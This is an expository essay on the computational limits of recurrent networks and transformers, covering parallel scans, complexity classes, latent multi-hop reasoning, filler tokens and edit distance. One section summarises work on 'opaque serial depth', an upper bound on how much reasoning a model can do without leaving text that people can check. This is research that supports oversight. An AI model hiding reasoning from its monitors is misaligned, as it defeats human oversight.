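In a linear recurrent network, each token determines a matrix A and a vector b, and the new state is A times the old state plus b. Applying (A₁, b₁) and then (A₂, b₂) to a state h gives

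A₂(A₁h + b₁) + b₂ = (A₂A₁)h + (A₂b₁ + b₂),

which is again a matrix times h plus a vector. Two updates therefore merge into one update of the same size. The grouping does not affect the result, so processors can merge neighbouring updates in pairs, as they do for carries or shuffles.

For example, suppose the state h is a single number and each input bit x changes h to 2h + x, which reads a binary number from left to right. The eight bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 take three rounds.

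| Round | Tokens covered by each block | Merged updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | 4h + 2, 4h + 3, 4h, 4h + 2 |
| 2 | 1–4, 5–8 | 16h + 11, 16h + 2 |
| 3 | 1–8 | 256h + 178 |

Starting from h = 0, the final state is 178, or 10110010 in binary. Training needs the state after every token, and these can also be computed from the blocks. The state after four tokens is 11. Applying the block for tokens 5–6 to 11 gives 44, and applying the seventh update to 44 gives 89. This second pass also takes about log n rounds.

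Merging updates in a tree takes more computation than applying them one at a time in a loop. With a state of 16 numbers, updating the state once takes 16² = 256 multiplications, but merging two updates takes 16³ = 4,096 with ordinary matrix multiplication.

Nonlinear updates don't merge in this way, because the combined function usually becomes more complicated with every step. For example, a network can compute the function 1 − |1 − 2h| with two ReLUs, and its graph on the interval from 0 to 1 has two straight pieces. Applying it twice gives four pieces, and applying it eight times gives 256. This function has a shortcut, but nobody knows a short description that works for nonlinear updates in general.

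Merrill and colleagues prove that linear recurrent networks, even with several layers, can solve only problems in the class PNC1. A problem is in PNC1 if a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications, with depth proportional to log n, can compute a number that is positive exactly when the answer is yes. PNC1 contains NC1 and lies inside L. Ordinary circuits with two-input gates can solve its problems in depth proportional to log n · log* n, and log* n is at most 5 for any sequence that a computer could store.

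A transformer built from two-input gates needs depth of about log n, because attention averages over all positions. A linear recurrent network can therefore be almost as parallel as a transformer without being limited to TC0. To that extent, the speculation that equally parallel designs share the transformer's limits was too pessimistic.

### What the update matrix can do

Early linear recurrent networks, such as the state-space models S4 and Mamba, use a diagonal matrix A, which multiplies each number in the state separately. For a state of 16 numbers, multiplying the matrices of two updates then takes 16 multiplications instead of 4,096. But the state becomes a sum of products of ordinary numbers, and constant-depth threshold circuits can multiply and add n numbers. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) uses this fact to prove that S4 and Mamba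 are in TC0. If TC0 and NC1 differ, these models cannot solve the five-card problem at every length. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (2024) extends this limit to numbers with polynomially many bits.

The result of multiplying matrices can depend on their order, as with shuffles, whereas order does not matter for ordinary numbers. Newer models therefore use matrices that mix the numbers in the state but take little memory to store. In DeltaNet, A is the identity matrix minus β·k·kᵀ, where the token determines the number β and the vector k. If k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 2, this matrix swaps the two numbers in the state. Any shuffle of five cards takes at most four swaps, so up to four such updates per token can track the cards exactly. RWKV-7 applies a similar correction to a diagonal matrix, and permutation-diagonal models multiply a diagonal matrix by one that reorders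 the entries.

| Recurrent network | Class that contains its problems | Depth with two-input gates, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, diagonal (S4, Mamba) | TC0 | log n |
| Linear, permutation-diagonal | NC1 | log n |
| Linear, diagonal plus correction (DeltaNet, RWKV-7) | PNC1 | log n · log* n |
| Nonlinear, about log n bits | L | (log n)² |
| Nonlinear, polynomially many bits | P | more than any power of log n, if NC ≠ P |

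In every row but the first, Merrill and colleagues or earlier authors show that the networks can solve problems as hard as any in the class. For DeltaNet and RWKV-7, the problem is to multiply a long list of 3×3 matrices with entries −1, 0 and 1 and decide whether one entry of the product is positive. Four layers are enough, because the first three can break each matrix into updates of the permitted form and the fourth can multiply the updates together.

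### Tests on tracking a hidden state

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* found, as expected, that a one-layer nonlinear recurrent network learned the five-card problem easily, while linear state-space models needed more layers as the sequences got longer. A variant of these models whose matrix depends on the input also learned the problem.

Merrill and colleagues trained five designs on 70,000 examples of size 1 to 100 and tested them on sizes up to 300. On multiplying 3×3 matrices modulo a fixed number, the nonlinear network, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 were nearly perfect at the training sizes and somewhat worse on longer lists. The transformer and Mamba did poorly at all lengths. On the graph problem with sorted edges, all five designs had high accuracy up to 100 nodes, but only the nonlinear network stayed nearly perfect up to 300. Both rankings fit the theory, but the matrix result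 is better evidence because the weaker designs failed even at the sizes they had trained on. On the graph problem, the four designs that did worse on larger graphs may have learned rules that don't extend to longer inputs, which also happens on tasks well within a network's complexity class.

A test like this can easily mislead, and parity is an example. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) trained single-layer networks on this task. Mamba2, a successor to Mamba, scored 51% and a transformer 53%, while two nonlinear recurrent networks scored 100%. They attribute Mamba2's failure to its linear updates. But a linear network can compute parity by keeping one number and multiplying it by −1 whenever it reads a 1. Mamba2 cannot do this because its multipliers are always positive. Parity is also in TC0, so the complexity classes do not explain the failure.

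*Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) separates these two difficulties. Mamba-3 uses complex multipliers, which can rotate the state, and repeated rotation by 72 degrees counts modulo 5. These rotations give the same result in any order, so the paper adds reflections, like those in DeltaNet, to let a single block track shuffles. It tests the model on counting modulo 5, the five-card problem, and a shell game in which the network must track the swaps it is shown.

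Another approach, from *Rational Transductors* (Mohri, 2026), is to attach a linear recurrence to a transformer. The network gives each token its own matrix, multiplies the matrices together in a tree, and adds the resulting states to the input of every transformer layer. Because the recurrence depends only on the tokens, the network needs only one tree. For a million tokens, a tree takes about 20 rounds, so a 40-layer network with one tree takes about 40 + 20 = 60 rounds. A stack of 40 recurrent layers takes about 40 × 20 = 800, because each layer's tree has to wait for the layer below. Mohri proves that the combined network stays within PNC1 and can solve the five-card problem at every length.

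The experiments use easier tasks, both in TC0. After training on sequences of 40 bits, the network counted modulo 5 with more than 99% accuracy on 1,000 bits, while an ordinary transformer fell to 20%, the level of guessing. After training on numbers of 10 to 40 digits, the network added 1,000-digit numbers without error, while the transformer got no 100-digit sum entirely right. The transformer in the counting test had little chance, because it used a separately learned vector for each position and those beyond 40 were still random at test time. The results do show that a rule learned by a recurrence on short inputs can hold on much longer ones, though Mohri helped by choosing a suitable type of matrix for each task.

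A third task was to compute the value of a 64-bit binary number, scaled to between 0 and 1. This is the same recurrence as in the worked example above. The linear network's mean squared error was about 6 × 10⁻⁹. A transformer and an LSTM, a standard nonlinear recurrent network, both had errors of about 0.08, no better than guessing the average. The LSTM failed on this task, which suits a linear update, even though it belongs to the more powerful class of networks.

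### Solving a nonlinear recurrence in parallel

Nonlinear recurrent networks can also be run on many processors. *Parallelizing non-linear sequential models over the sequence length* (Lim, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) presents a version of this method called DEER. It starts with a guess for all the states at once and replaces the nonlinear update with a linear approximation near each guessed state. A tree can then compute all the states in about log n rounds. These states become the next guess, and the procedure repeats until the guesses stop changing. This is Newton's method for solving equations, with one equation per token.

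Suppose the update changes h to 1/(1 + h) and the network starts from 0. The first states are 1, 0.5, 0.667, 0.6 and 0.625. If we guess 0.5 for all of the first eight states, the largest error is 0.056 after one iteration, 0.001 after two and 0.0000002 after three. Three iterations of three rounds each take nine rounds, which is no faster than eight sequential steps. For a sequence of a thousand steps, three iterations still give about the same accuracy, and each takes about ten rounds in each direction through the tree.

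*Towards Scalable and Stable Parallelization of Nonlinear RNNs* (2024) proves that the method always reaches the right answer eventually, because each iteration makes at least one more state exact, starting from the first. In the worst case, it needs as many iterations as there are tokens, which makes it slower than the plain loop.

The number of iterations Newton's method needs depends mostly on whether the network shrinks or amplifies small errors. Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, measure this with the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which a small difference between two states grows or shrinks. The folding function 1 − |1 − 2h| doubles small differences at every step, so an error of one millionth in the first state can grow to the size of the state itself in about 20 steps. A list of states can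 therefore satisfy all the equations exactly except one, miss that one by a millionth, and still be completely wrong from about the twentieth state on. Newton's method works by reducing the errors in the equations, so it gets almost no signal about such a mistake.

In networks where differences shrink at a steady rate, mistakes fade, and Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the parallel method takes time proportional to at most (log n)². For chaotic networks, the method converges too slowly to be useful. *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) reports this problem in training networks to imitate chaotic physical systems, where the method's matrices grow without limit.

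None of this contradicts the theorem about nonlinear networks, which concerns the worst case. If Newton's method needed at most a fixed power of log n iterations for every nonlinear network with polynomially many digits, it would put a P-complete problem in NC. It is provably fast for a much more limited set of networks. If differences between states shrink whatever the states are, two runs that differ only in their early tokens end up in nearly the same state, so the network gradually forgets its early input. The network that stores a stack in one number cannot work this way. Pushing a bit halves any error in the number, but popping the bit doubles it again, so the error returns just when the network needs the stored information.

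Parallel methods often work well on real networks. Danieli and colleagues used Newton's method to train nonlinear recurrent language models with 7 billion parameters. Three iterations were enough in every case, and the method ran up to 665 times faster than a plain sequential loop. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026), a guide to these methods, reports that their running time often grows in proportion to the sequence length in practice, although they are still faster than the loop.

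This speedup also required giving up some expressive power. Danieli and colleagues made the matrices in their recurrent networks diagonal, or nearly so, to reduce the computation needed to multiply them. Each number in the state (or each pair, in their version of the LSTM) then evolves separately, and only later parts of the layer mix them. The proof that nonlinear networks can solve P-complete problems relies on several numbers in the state interacting at every step, so it does not directly apply to these networks.

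Merrill and colleagues leave open whether the extra power of nonlinear networks is worth an extra factor of log n in parallel time. The language models in *ParaRNN* show little sign of a benefit so far. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The linear Mamba2 scored 8.62, the two nonlinear networks 9.16 and 9.19, and the transformer 9.55.

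## How much do the classes say about inputs of real size?

The extra power of nonlinear recurrent networks may matter little in practice because the theorems behind it concern inputs that grow without limit. Complexity classes describe how fast depth and size must grow with input length, while a real network has a fixed number of layers and a maximum input length. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that theorists assume a transformer can read strings of any length, as a finite automaton can, although a real model has a limit of about 256,000 tokens.

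### A fixed network and a growing chain

At any one input size, the classes rule nothing out. A lookup table with a row for every possible input can answer any yes-or-no question about the input in a few levels of gates, although for 64-bit inputs it needs about 1.8 × 10^19 rows.

A network can also solve a P-complete problem up to some size without such a table. If a transformer has one position per gate, each layer can evaluate one more level of a circuit, as a looped transformer does in each round. A network with 40 layers can therefore evaluate any circuit with up to 40 levels, and so any circuit with up to 40 gates. If 41 gates form a chain in which each needs the output of the one before, the network has no layer left to evaluate the last gate.

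The class of a problem matters more when we ask how much extra layers help. With this method, doubling the number of layers doubles the length of the chain that can be evaluated. Connectivity is in NC, and Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for it needs 18 + 2⌈log n⌉ layers for n nodes, so going from 40 layers to 80 makes the largest graph it can handle about a million times larger.

| Layers | Longest chain of gates, one per layer | Largest graph for connectivity |
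|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 2 nodes |
| 28 | 28 | 32 nodes |
| 40 | 40 | 2,048 nodes |
| 80 | 80 | about 2 billion nodes |

Below 28 layers, the parallel construction handles smaller problems than the other one, because its bookkeeping takes 18 layers, more than the shortcut saves. Other fast parallel algorithms need even larger inputs before they save steps. Aside from its matching steps, Aggarwal and Anderson's any-order depth-first search takes about (log n)³ rounds, or 216 for a graph of 64 nodes. On the same graph, a plain search that looks at all of a node's neighbours at once needs at most 126 steps, 63 forward and 63 back. Even ignoring constant factors, (log n)³ is smaller than n only when n is above about 1,000.

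A limit on input length also makes TC0 and NC1 harder to tell apart. The base-2 logarithm of 256,000 is about 18, so a 40-layer network that accepts inputs up to that length always has more than 2 log n layers. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula for regular languages, 4 × 18 + 5 = 77 layers are enough for the five-card problem at that length. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer of fixed depth must fail on this problem at some input length, but the theorem does not give that length.

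### Processors that the network doesn't have

NC allows any polynomial number of processors, which may be far more than a network's width provides. The construction for connectivity needs n² + n³ tokens, so a window of 256,000 tokens has room for only 63 nodes. At that size it needs 30 layers, while a graph network that covers one edge per layer needs at most 62. The saving is about twofold, much smaller than the table above suggests. A transformer needs only n positions if each position's vector holds a whole row of the edge table, but the vectors then grow with the graph.

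A parallel algorithm can also do far more work than a sequential one. *The Parallel Complexity of Growth Models*, by Machta and Greenlaw, studies physical processes that look sequential. In Eden growth, for example, a cluster gains one particle at a time at a random place on its edge, so each step depends on the shape so far. Earlier researchers had found an equivalent description in which every site has a random waiting time and joins the cluster when the quickest path from the start reaches it. Finding quickest paths is easy to parallelise with the repeated squaring used for connectivity, replacing ANDs and ORs with sums and minimums.

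For N sites, this takes about (log N)² time on N³/log N processors. With 1,000 sites, that is about 100 steps on 100 million processors, or 10 billion operations. A sequential method finds the paths from one starting site in about N² steps, or a million. The parallel method therefore needs about 10,000 processors to match one processor running the sequential method, and with 1,000 processors it is about ten times slower.

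In 1990 Clyde Kruskal, Larry Rudolph and Marc Snir proposed classes that take this waste into account. They sorted algorithms by how much the running time falls and how much extra work the parallel version does. They were most interested in EP, the class of algorithms that reduce the running time by a power of n and do at most a constant factor more work than the sequential method. EP doesn't require the running time to be polynomial in log n, so a P-complete problem can belong to it.

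### Large speed-ups for P-complete problems

Jeffrey Vitter and Roger Simons showed in 1986 that several P-complete problems can be solved much faster with many processors when the input is dense. One is the circuit value problem for circuits that have no NOT gates and whose gates may have any number of inputs.

Suppose such a circuit has 1,000 gates and 400,000 wires. A single processor can evaluate it in 400,000 steps by looking at every wire once. Many processors can go through the gates in order, each gate after its inputs, and handle all the wires that leave a gate at once. If the gate's value is 1, they mark every OR gate it feeds as 1. If its value is 0, they mark every AND gate it feeds as 0. An OR gate that is still unmarked when its turn comes is 0, and an unmarked AND gate is 1. This takes 1,000 rounds and 400,000 operations. By Brent's bound, 400 processors need at most 400,000/400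 + 1,000 = 2,000 steps, which is 200 times faster than one processor.

The method takes at least as many rounds as there are gates. If each gate has only two inputs, there are about twice as many wires as gates, so the method gains almost nothing. Fixed-order depth-first search behaves the same way. Checking all of a node's neighbours at once saves many steps on a dense graph but few on a sparse one. This is why a graph network can finish the search in about n rounds on a dense graph, with little gain on a sparse one.

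Any-order depth-first search is in NC, at least for undirected graphs, but the NC algorithms for it do an enormous amount of work. In 2023 Mohsen Ghaffari, Christoph Grunau and Jiahao Qu published a different algorithm that takes about √n parallel time and does almost as little work as the sequential search, up to logarithmic factors. For a million nodes, √n is 1,000. This algorithm is too slow for NC, but it is the one to use on any machine that somebody might build. So with a realistic number of processors, the best method for a problem in NC may give only a partial speed-up, just like the best method for a dense P-complete problem.

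### Typical inputs and approximate answers

P-completeness concerns exact answers on the worst inputs. Experimenters usually measure a network's average accuracy on sampled inputs, and high average accuracy can be much easier to achieve.

One P-complete problem from earlier is to go through a graph's nodes in numerical order and add each one that fits to an independent set. Processors can build the same set in rounds, each time adding every remaining node that comes before all its remaining neighbours and then deleting those neighbours. If 1,024 nodes form a line and are numbered from one end to the other, only one node qualifies per round, so the method takes 512 rounds. If the nodes are numbered at random, a node comes before both its neighbours with probability 1/3, so about a third of the nodes join in the first round. Guy Blelloch, Jeremy Fineman and Julian Shun proved in 2012 that,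 on every graph, a random order almost always needs at most about (log n)² rounds. The orders that need many more rounds contain long chains of dependence, and they are rare.

Random inputs are easier than the worst ones for some problems but not for others. In the five-card problem, random sequences are as hard as any others, because we can disguise any sequence as a random one. Physical growth models may include both kinds. According to Machta and Greenlaw, an earlier paper proved that a natural version of diffusion-limited aggregation, in which particles wander at random until they stick to a cluster, is P-complete. Machta and Greenlaw take this as a sign that the process has to unfold step by step. But the proof covers the worst possible choice of random moves, so typical clusters could still be easy to grow in parallel.

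Accepting an approximate answer can also make a problem easier. Maximum flow is P-complete when the pipes' capacities can be very large numbers, but finding a flow within 1% of the largest reduces to bipartite matching, which is in NC. We first find the route whose narrowest pipe is as wide as possible, and call that width B. The largest flow is at least B. With m pipes it is at most m·B, because the pipes wider than B do not connect the two ends, so all the flow has to cross pipes of width B or less. We then cap every capacity at m·B and round it down to a multiple of B/(100m). The rounding removes at most B/100 across all m pipes, which is at most 1% of the largest flow. Counted in these multiples, the capacities are whole numbers up to 100m², or 250,000 for 50 pipes, which is small enough for the reduction.

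The same trick fails for linear programming in general. Translating a circuit into inequalities forces the variable for the output gate to be exactly 0 or 1. Even estimating its maximum to within a factor of two would be enough to determine the circuit's output, so approximate linear programming is as hard to parallelise as the exact version.

### Steps that language models take without writing

When language models must answer without writing out intermediate steps, the chains of facts they can follow are much shorter than their number of layers might suggest. If each layer could do one step that depends on the previous one, a model with 60 layers could follow a chain of 60 facts. The usual test is a "multi-hop" question such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon.

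*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), an early study, fine-tuned models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models could not combine two invented facts without writing out their reasoning, though they could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew.

Ryan Greenblatt's January 2026 post, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tests newer models on facts they had already learned. In some runs, he added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler tokens, which carry no information about the answer. He designed the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

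| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023), best setting | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025), no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025), no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than the older Opus 4, so the trend is not smooth. The Gemini figures are a little uncertain because a few responses may have included reasoning that Greenblatt couldn't see. Users cannot switch off that model's reasoning, so he started its answer for it and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong.

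Models handle facts more easily when they can look them up in parallel. Gemini 3 Pro with filler correctly answered 89% of questions that asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Euler died. Its accuracy fell to 36% when the question asked which element has such a sum as its atomic number. That question adds only one lookup, but the model can't do it until it has the sum.

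Recalling facts from the weights is part of the difficulty, along with the limited number of layers. When Greenblatt put the relevant tables of facts into the prompt and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 was perfect on two and three steps and above 75% on four. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes earlier work that helps explain this. Models tend to find the first fact in early layers and the second in later ones, and copying a late internal state back into an early layer corrected up to 66% of wrong answers. The first result often seems to arrive after the layers that could have used it.

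Models also need a great deal of training before they can reason in two steps. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models trained on a trillion tokens recalled single facts from the prompt almost perfectly, but most did little better than guessing on questions that needed two steps. When the prompt contained no background text, only the transformers with 8 billion parameters reached about 50% accuracy. Combining attention with recurrent layers did not make two-step reasoning reliable either. These models are far smaller than Gemini 3 Pro, and the paper acknowledges that larger ones may do better.

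### What filler tokens add

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that filler tokens did not help Claude 2 or GPT-3.5, although small transformers could learn to use them on some tasks. Brauer and colleagues found large gains in two newer open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One of their tasks is to solve a short system of equations. For example, if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? The model has to find 102, 81, 243 and 164 in turn. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. But on adding two recalled facts, DeepSeek V3 gained only three points.

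Filler placed before the question did not help, which suggests that the models use the extra positions to work on the question. Brauer and colleagues also replaced a model's internal states at the filler positions with states from a second question that had a different middle value. This changed the answer in about 35% of cases, and the second question's answer rose from rank 236 to rank 15 among the model's candidates.

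The extra filler positions don't seem to give the model a longer chain of steps. When Brauer and colleagues decoded the internal states, the intermediate values appeared in the same order from early to late layers as without filler, but were spread over more positions. In a written chain of thought, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This fits the theorems on padding, in which blank tokens add width but no depth. The extra width probably makes each step more reliable, and four dependent steps fit easily within the layers of a large model.

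*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on three tasks and found that filler improved accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, but not in every model. All 17 kinds of filler helped Qwen3-235B count the variables in a piece of code, but none helped it with multi-step arithmetic. Filler can also affect accuracy for reasons other than extra computation. Qwen3.5-397B scored 90.6% on four-digit multiplication without filler and close to zero with filler made of ordinary words, because it stopped giving short answers. In one test of Qwen3-235B on multiplication, filler helped even when the filler positions could not attend to the question, so that gain can't have come from extra work on the problem.

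### A bound on depth from the architecture

Measurements like these depend on the prompt and require an existing model. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind calculate an upper bound from the architecture alone, to learn how much sequential reasoning a model can do without leaving text that people can check.

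Opaque serial depth measures a whole computation written as a circuit in which each gate combines at most two numbers. It is the length of the longest path through this circuit that does not pass through anything readable. For example, a layer of four units that reads four numbers has depth 4, with 1 for the multiplications, 2 for the sum and 1 for the ReLU. If written tokens count as readable, a transformer's opaque serial depth is that of a single pass, however long its chain of thought is.

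Their bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model is 4,370 + 8·log T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the text adds only 8. At the model's maximum length, this comes to 4,490. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, allow a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and get 1,954 for the same model. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and S tokens, they give the approximation

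L · (4⌈log d⌉ + ⌈log S⌉ + 17).

With 26 layers, d = 1,152 and S = 32,768, this is 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the detailed count.

| Model | Bound | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1,954 | Sheffield and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | Brown-Cohen and colleagues |
| Deepest open model that reasons in text | under 17,000 | Sheffield and colleagues |
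| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* |
| DiffusionGemma, if its intermediate states are readable | 23,571 | *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are not | 608,016 | *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* |

Figures from different sources are not directly comparable. The last three rows come from *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), which used an automatic calculator. Brown-Cohen and colleagues found that their own calculator gave results about 28% higher than counting by hand on the Gemma 3 models. Comparing the last three rows with each other is more useful. DiffusionGemma revises a whole block of text over many steps and passes some internal numbers from one step to the next. Its bound is almost 29 times that of the ordinary Gemma model if people cannot read those numbers, and 1.1 times if they can.

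The definition must also account for lookup tables, which are shallow but huge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the circuit's size to be polynomial in the number of parameters. Sheffield and colleagues object that this has no clear meaning for a single network, since any size is polynomial in something. They instead set a limit of 10^26 gates, which is too few for a complete lookup table on inputs longer than about 86 bits.

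The measure uses the shallowest circuit within the limit, so a linear recurrent network counts as only moderately deeper than a transformer, even if the recurrent network runs one token at a time. If a model feeds its internal state back into its first layer for 1,000 steps, with no text in between, its bound is 1,000 times that of a single pass.

The depth of open models has grown roughly in proportion to the fourth root of the parameters they use per token. From this, Sheffield and colleagues estimate that depth grows about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy on Greenblatt's two-step questions rose from about 10% to 60%, so much of that improvement probably came from using layers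 better rather than adding more.

A bound of thousands is also far above the three dependent facts that the best models could sometimes follow. Most of the depth comes from adding up long lists of numbers, and a single layer of the smallest Gemma 3 model already has a depth of about 75. The count also includes steps that could not carry out any reasoning. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a procedure with no learned weights that repeatedly rescales 16 numbers adds 200 to the depth of every layer, or 12,200 in total. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition.

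## How would one judge a new task?

A bound on a network's depth is useful only alongside an estimate of how much depth the task needs. The task's complexity class gives part of that estimate, and the rest comes from the number of steps and processors that known algorithms use at the input sizes we care about.

### From the task to a choice

We first have to state the task exactly, because a small change in wording can change its class. For example, depth-first search changes class when the order of visiting neighbours is fixed. The form of the answer matters too. Deciding whether a set of if-then rules leads to a conclusion takes polynomial time, but finding the shortest derivation is NP-hard, because choosing which intermediate facts to derive can amount to covering a list of items with as few sets as possible. We also need to know how long the inputs will be and whether an approximate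 answer is good enough.

Many standard problems are listed in catalogues such as the one by Greenlaw and colleagues. A problem that isn't listed is in NC if short summaries of neighbouring blocks of the input combine quickly into a summary of the same length, because processors can then merge them in a tree. It is also in NC if a machine can guess a solution piece by piece and check it while storing only a few positions and counters, since NL lies inside NC2. A task in P is P-complete if its instances can encode circuits of AND and OR gates whose outputs feed several other gates.

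Some estimates of difficulty rest on conjectures, which need checking against recent results. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) lists three standard conjectures about running time that AI-assisted or AI-written algorithms refuted in October 2026 alone.

The next step is to find the best parallel algorithm and note its work, parallel time and number of processors. We can then use Brent's bound to estimate its running time with one processor for each of the network's positions, and compare that time with the number of layers, multiplied by the number of rounds if the network loops. For written reasoning, we look at the work of the best sequential algorithm instead.

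If a parallel algorithm's running time fits within the network's layers and its processors fit within the positions, it makes sense to train the network on that algorithm. If only the time is too long, the network needs more layers or must reuse its existing ones. Writing out intermediate steps suits tasks with little total work, even highly sequential ones. When the work is large or the answer must be right every time, the best choice is usually an ordinary program that the network calls as a tool. The network then only has to put the problem into the program's input format.

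### Edit distance

The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. The usual method fills in a table. The cell in row i and column j holds the distance between the first i characters of one string and the first j of the other.

Each cell gets the smallest of three numbers, which are the value above plus 1, the value to the left plus 1, and the value diagonally above and to the left (plus 1 if the two characters differ). If those neighbours hold 4, 2 and 3 and the characters differ, the cell gets min(5, 3, 4) = 3. For two strings of 1,000 characters each, a single processor makes a million of these updates.

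Cells on a diagonal that runs from bottom left to top right do not depend on one another, so 1,000 processors can fill in the table one diagonal at a time, in 1,999 steps. No schedule can take fewer steps, because the last cell depends on a chain of 1,999 cells. *String Editing on an SIMD Hypercube Multicomputer* lists several hardware designs from the 1980s whose running time also grows in proportion to the sum of the two lengths.

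*Efficient Parallel Algorithms for String Editing and Related Problems* (Apostolico, Atallah and colleagues, 1987) gives a faster method that does not follow this chain. It treats the table as a grid in which each move right, down or diagonally has the weight of one edit, so the edit distance is the total weight of the lowest-weight path from the top left corner to the bottom right. The method cuts the grid into quarters, and the quarters into quarters again. For each piece, it computes the lowest-weight path from every point on the top or left edge to every point on the bottom or right edge.

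To join two neighbouring pieces, processors look for the best point at which to cross the shared edge for each pair of starting and end points. With pieces of side 500, there are about 1,000 starting points, 1,000 end points and 500 crossing points, or 500 million combinations. But as the end point moves along the border, the best crossing point moves in only one direction. Processors can therefore find the best crossing for the middle end point first, then search only one side of it for earlier end points and only the other side for later ones. Repeating this halving takes about 6,000 sums for each starting point instead of 500,000.

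The final version takes time proportional to log m · log n with mn/log m processors, for strings of lengths m and n.

| Method for two 1,000-character strings | Steps | Processors | Steps × processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cell at a time | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 million |
| One diagonal at a time | 1,999 | 1,000 | 2 million |
| Apostolico and colleagues, ignoring constant factors | 100 | 100,000 | 10 million |

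So the problem is in NC, and it stays in NC if the output must be the edits themselves, with a fixed preference when several are equally good. Once all the cells are known, each has a single preferred neighbour to step back to. Processors can then jump back along the path as they do in a depth-first tree, which takes 11 rounds for up to 2,000 steps.

A 40-layer network that fills in one diagonal per layer can handle strings of at most 20 characters in a single pass, since the table for that length has 39 diagonals. The faster method needs about 100 rounds at length 1,000, and probably more with constant factors, so it does not fit in 40 layers either. Knowing that the problem is in NC does not settle whether a fixed number of layers is enough at every length, because that depends on whether the problem is in TC0.

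For a looped network, the class implies that a number of rounds polynomial in log n is enough, given enough blank tokens. At this size, though, the diagonal method may be the better choice, because the 2,000 input positions already provide all the processors it needs. The faster method needs about 100,000 positions and has to store on the order of a million numbers.

Written reasoning suits this task badly, despite the task's complexity class. Writing one token per cell would take a million tokens, about four times a 256,000-token window. Better algorithms are unlikely to reduce the work much if the answer must be exact. Gorbachev (2026), in *Edit Distance Approximation*, notes that nobody has an exact algorithm whose running time grows like N^(2−δ) for any constant δ > 0, where N is the total length. Such an algorithm would refute the orthogonal vectors hypothesis, which October's refutations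 did not overturn. Under this hypothesis, given two lists of vectors made of 0s and 1s, finding a vector from each list with no 1 in the same place takes about as long as trying every pair.

Much less work is needed if the strings are nearly the same. When the edit distance is k, the Landau–Vishkin algorithm takes time proportional to N + k², which is 2,900 for N = 2,000 and k = 30. For each number of edits and each offset between the strings, it records how far along the strings those edits can reach. With up to 30 edits, there are 31² = 961 entries. Each entry needs one search for the next mismatch, which many positions can do in parallel, so a chain of about a thousand tokens might be enough.

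Accepting an approximate answer can also reduce the work. Gorbachev cites OpenAI's October algorithm, which comes within any chosen percentage of the true distance in nearly linear time when every edit costs the same. If the costs may be arbitrary, Gorbachev proves that even a very rough approximation takes about N² time unless the orthogonal vectors hypothesis is false. This holds even for an alphabet of three symbols.

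Experiments are needed to show whether training finds any of these methods. The CLRS benchmark includes a special case of string editing, the longest common subsequence. The network in *Attention at Absolute Zero* produced its answer to that task after eight rounds, far fewer than a sweep along the diagonals would take, but this result is only for the 64-node test size. For exact distances between strings of 1,000 characters, a tool is the obvious choice, since an ordinary program fills in a million cells in a few milliseconds.

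### Inference from if-then rules

Rules of the form "if A and B, then C" are called Horn clauses. Deciding whether a list of facts and such rules leads to a given conclusion is P-complete, because the rules can imitate a circuit without NOT gates. An AND gate C with inputs A and B becomes the rule "if A and B, then C". An OR gate becomes two rules, "if A, then C" and "if B, then C". The facts are the circuit's inputs that equal 1.

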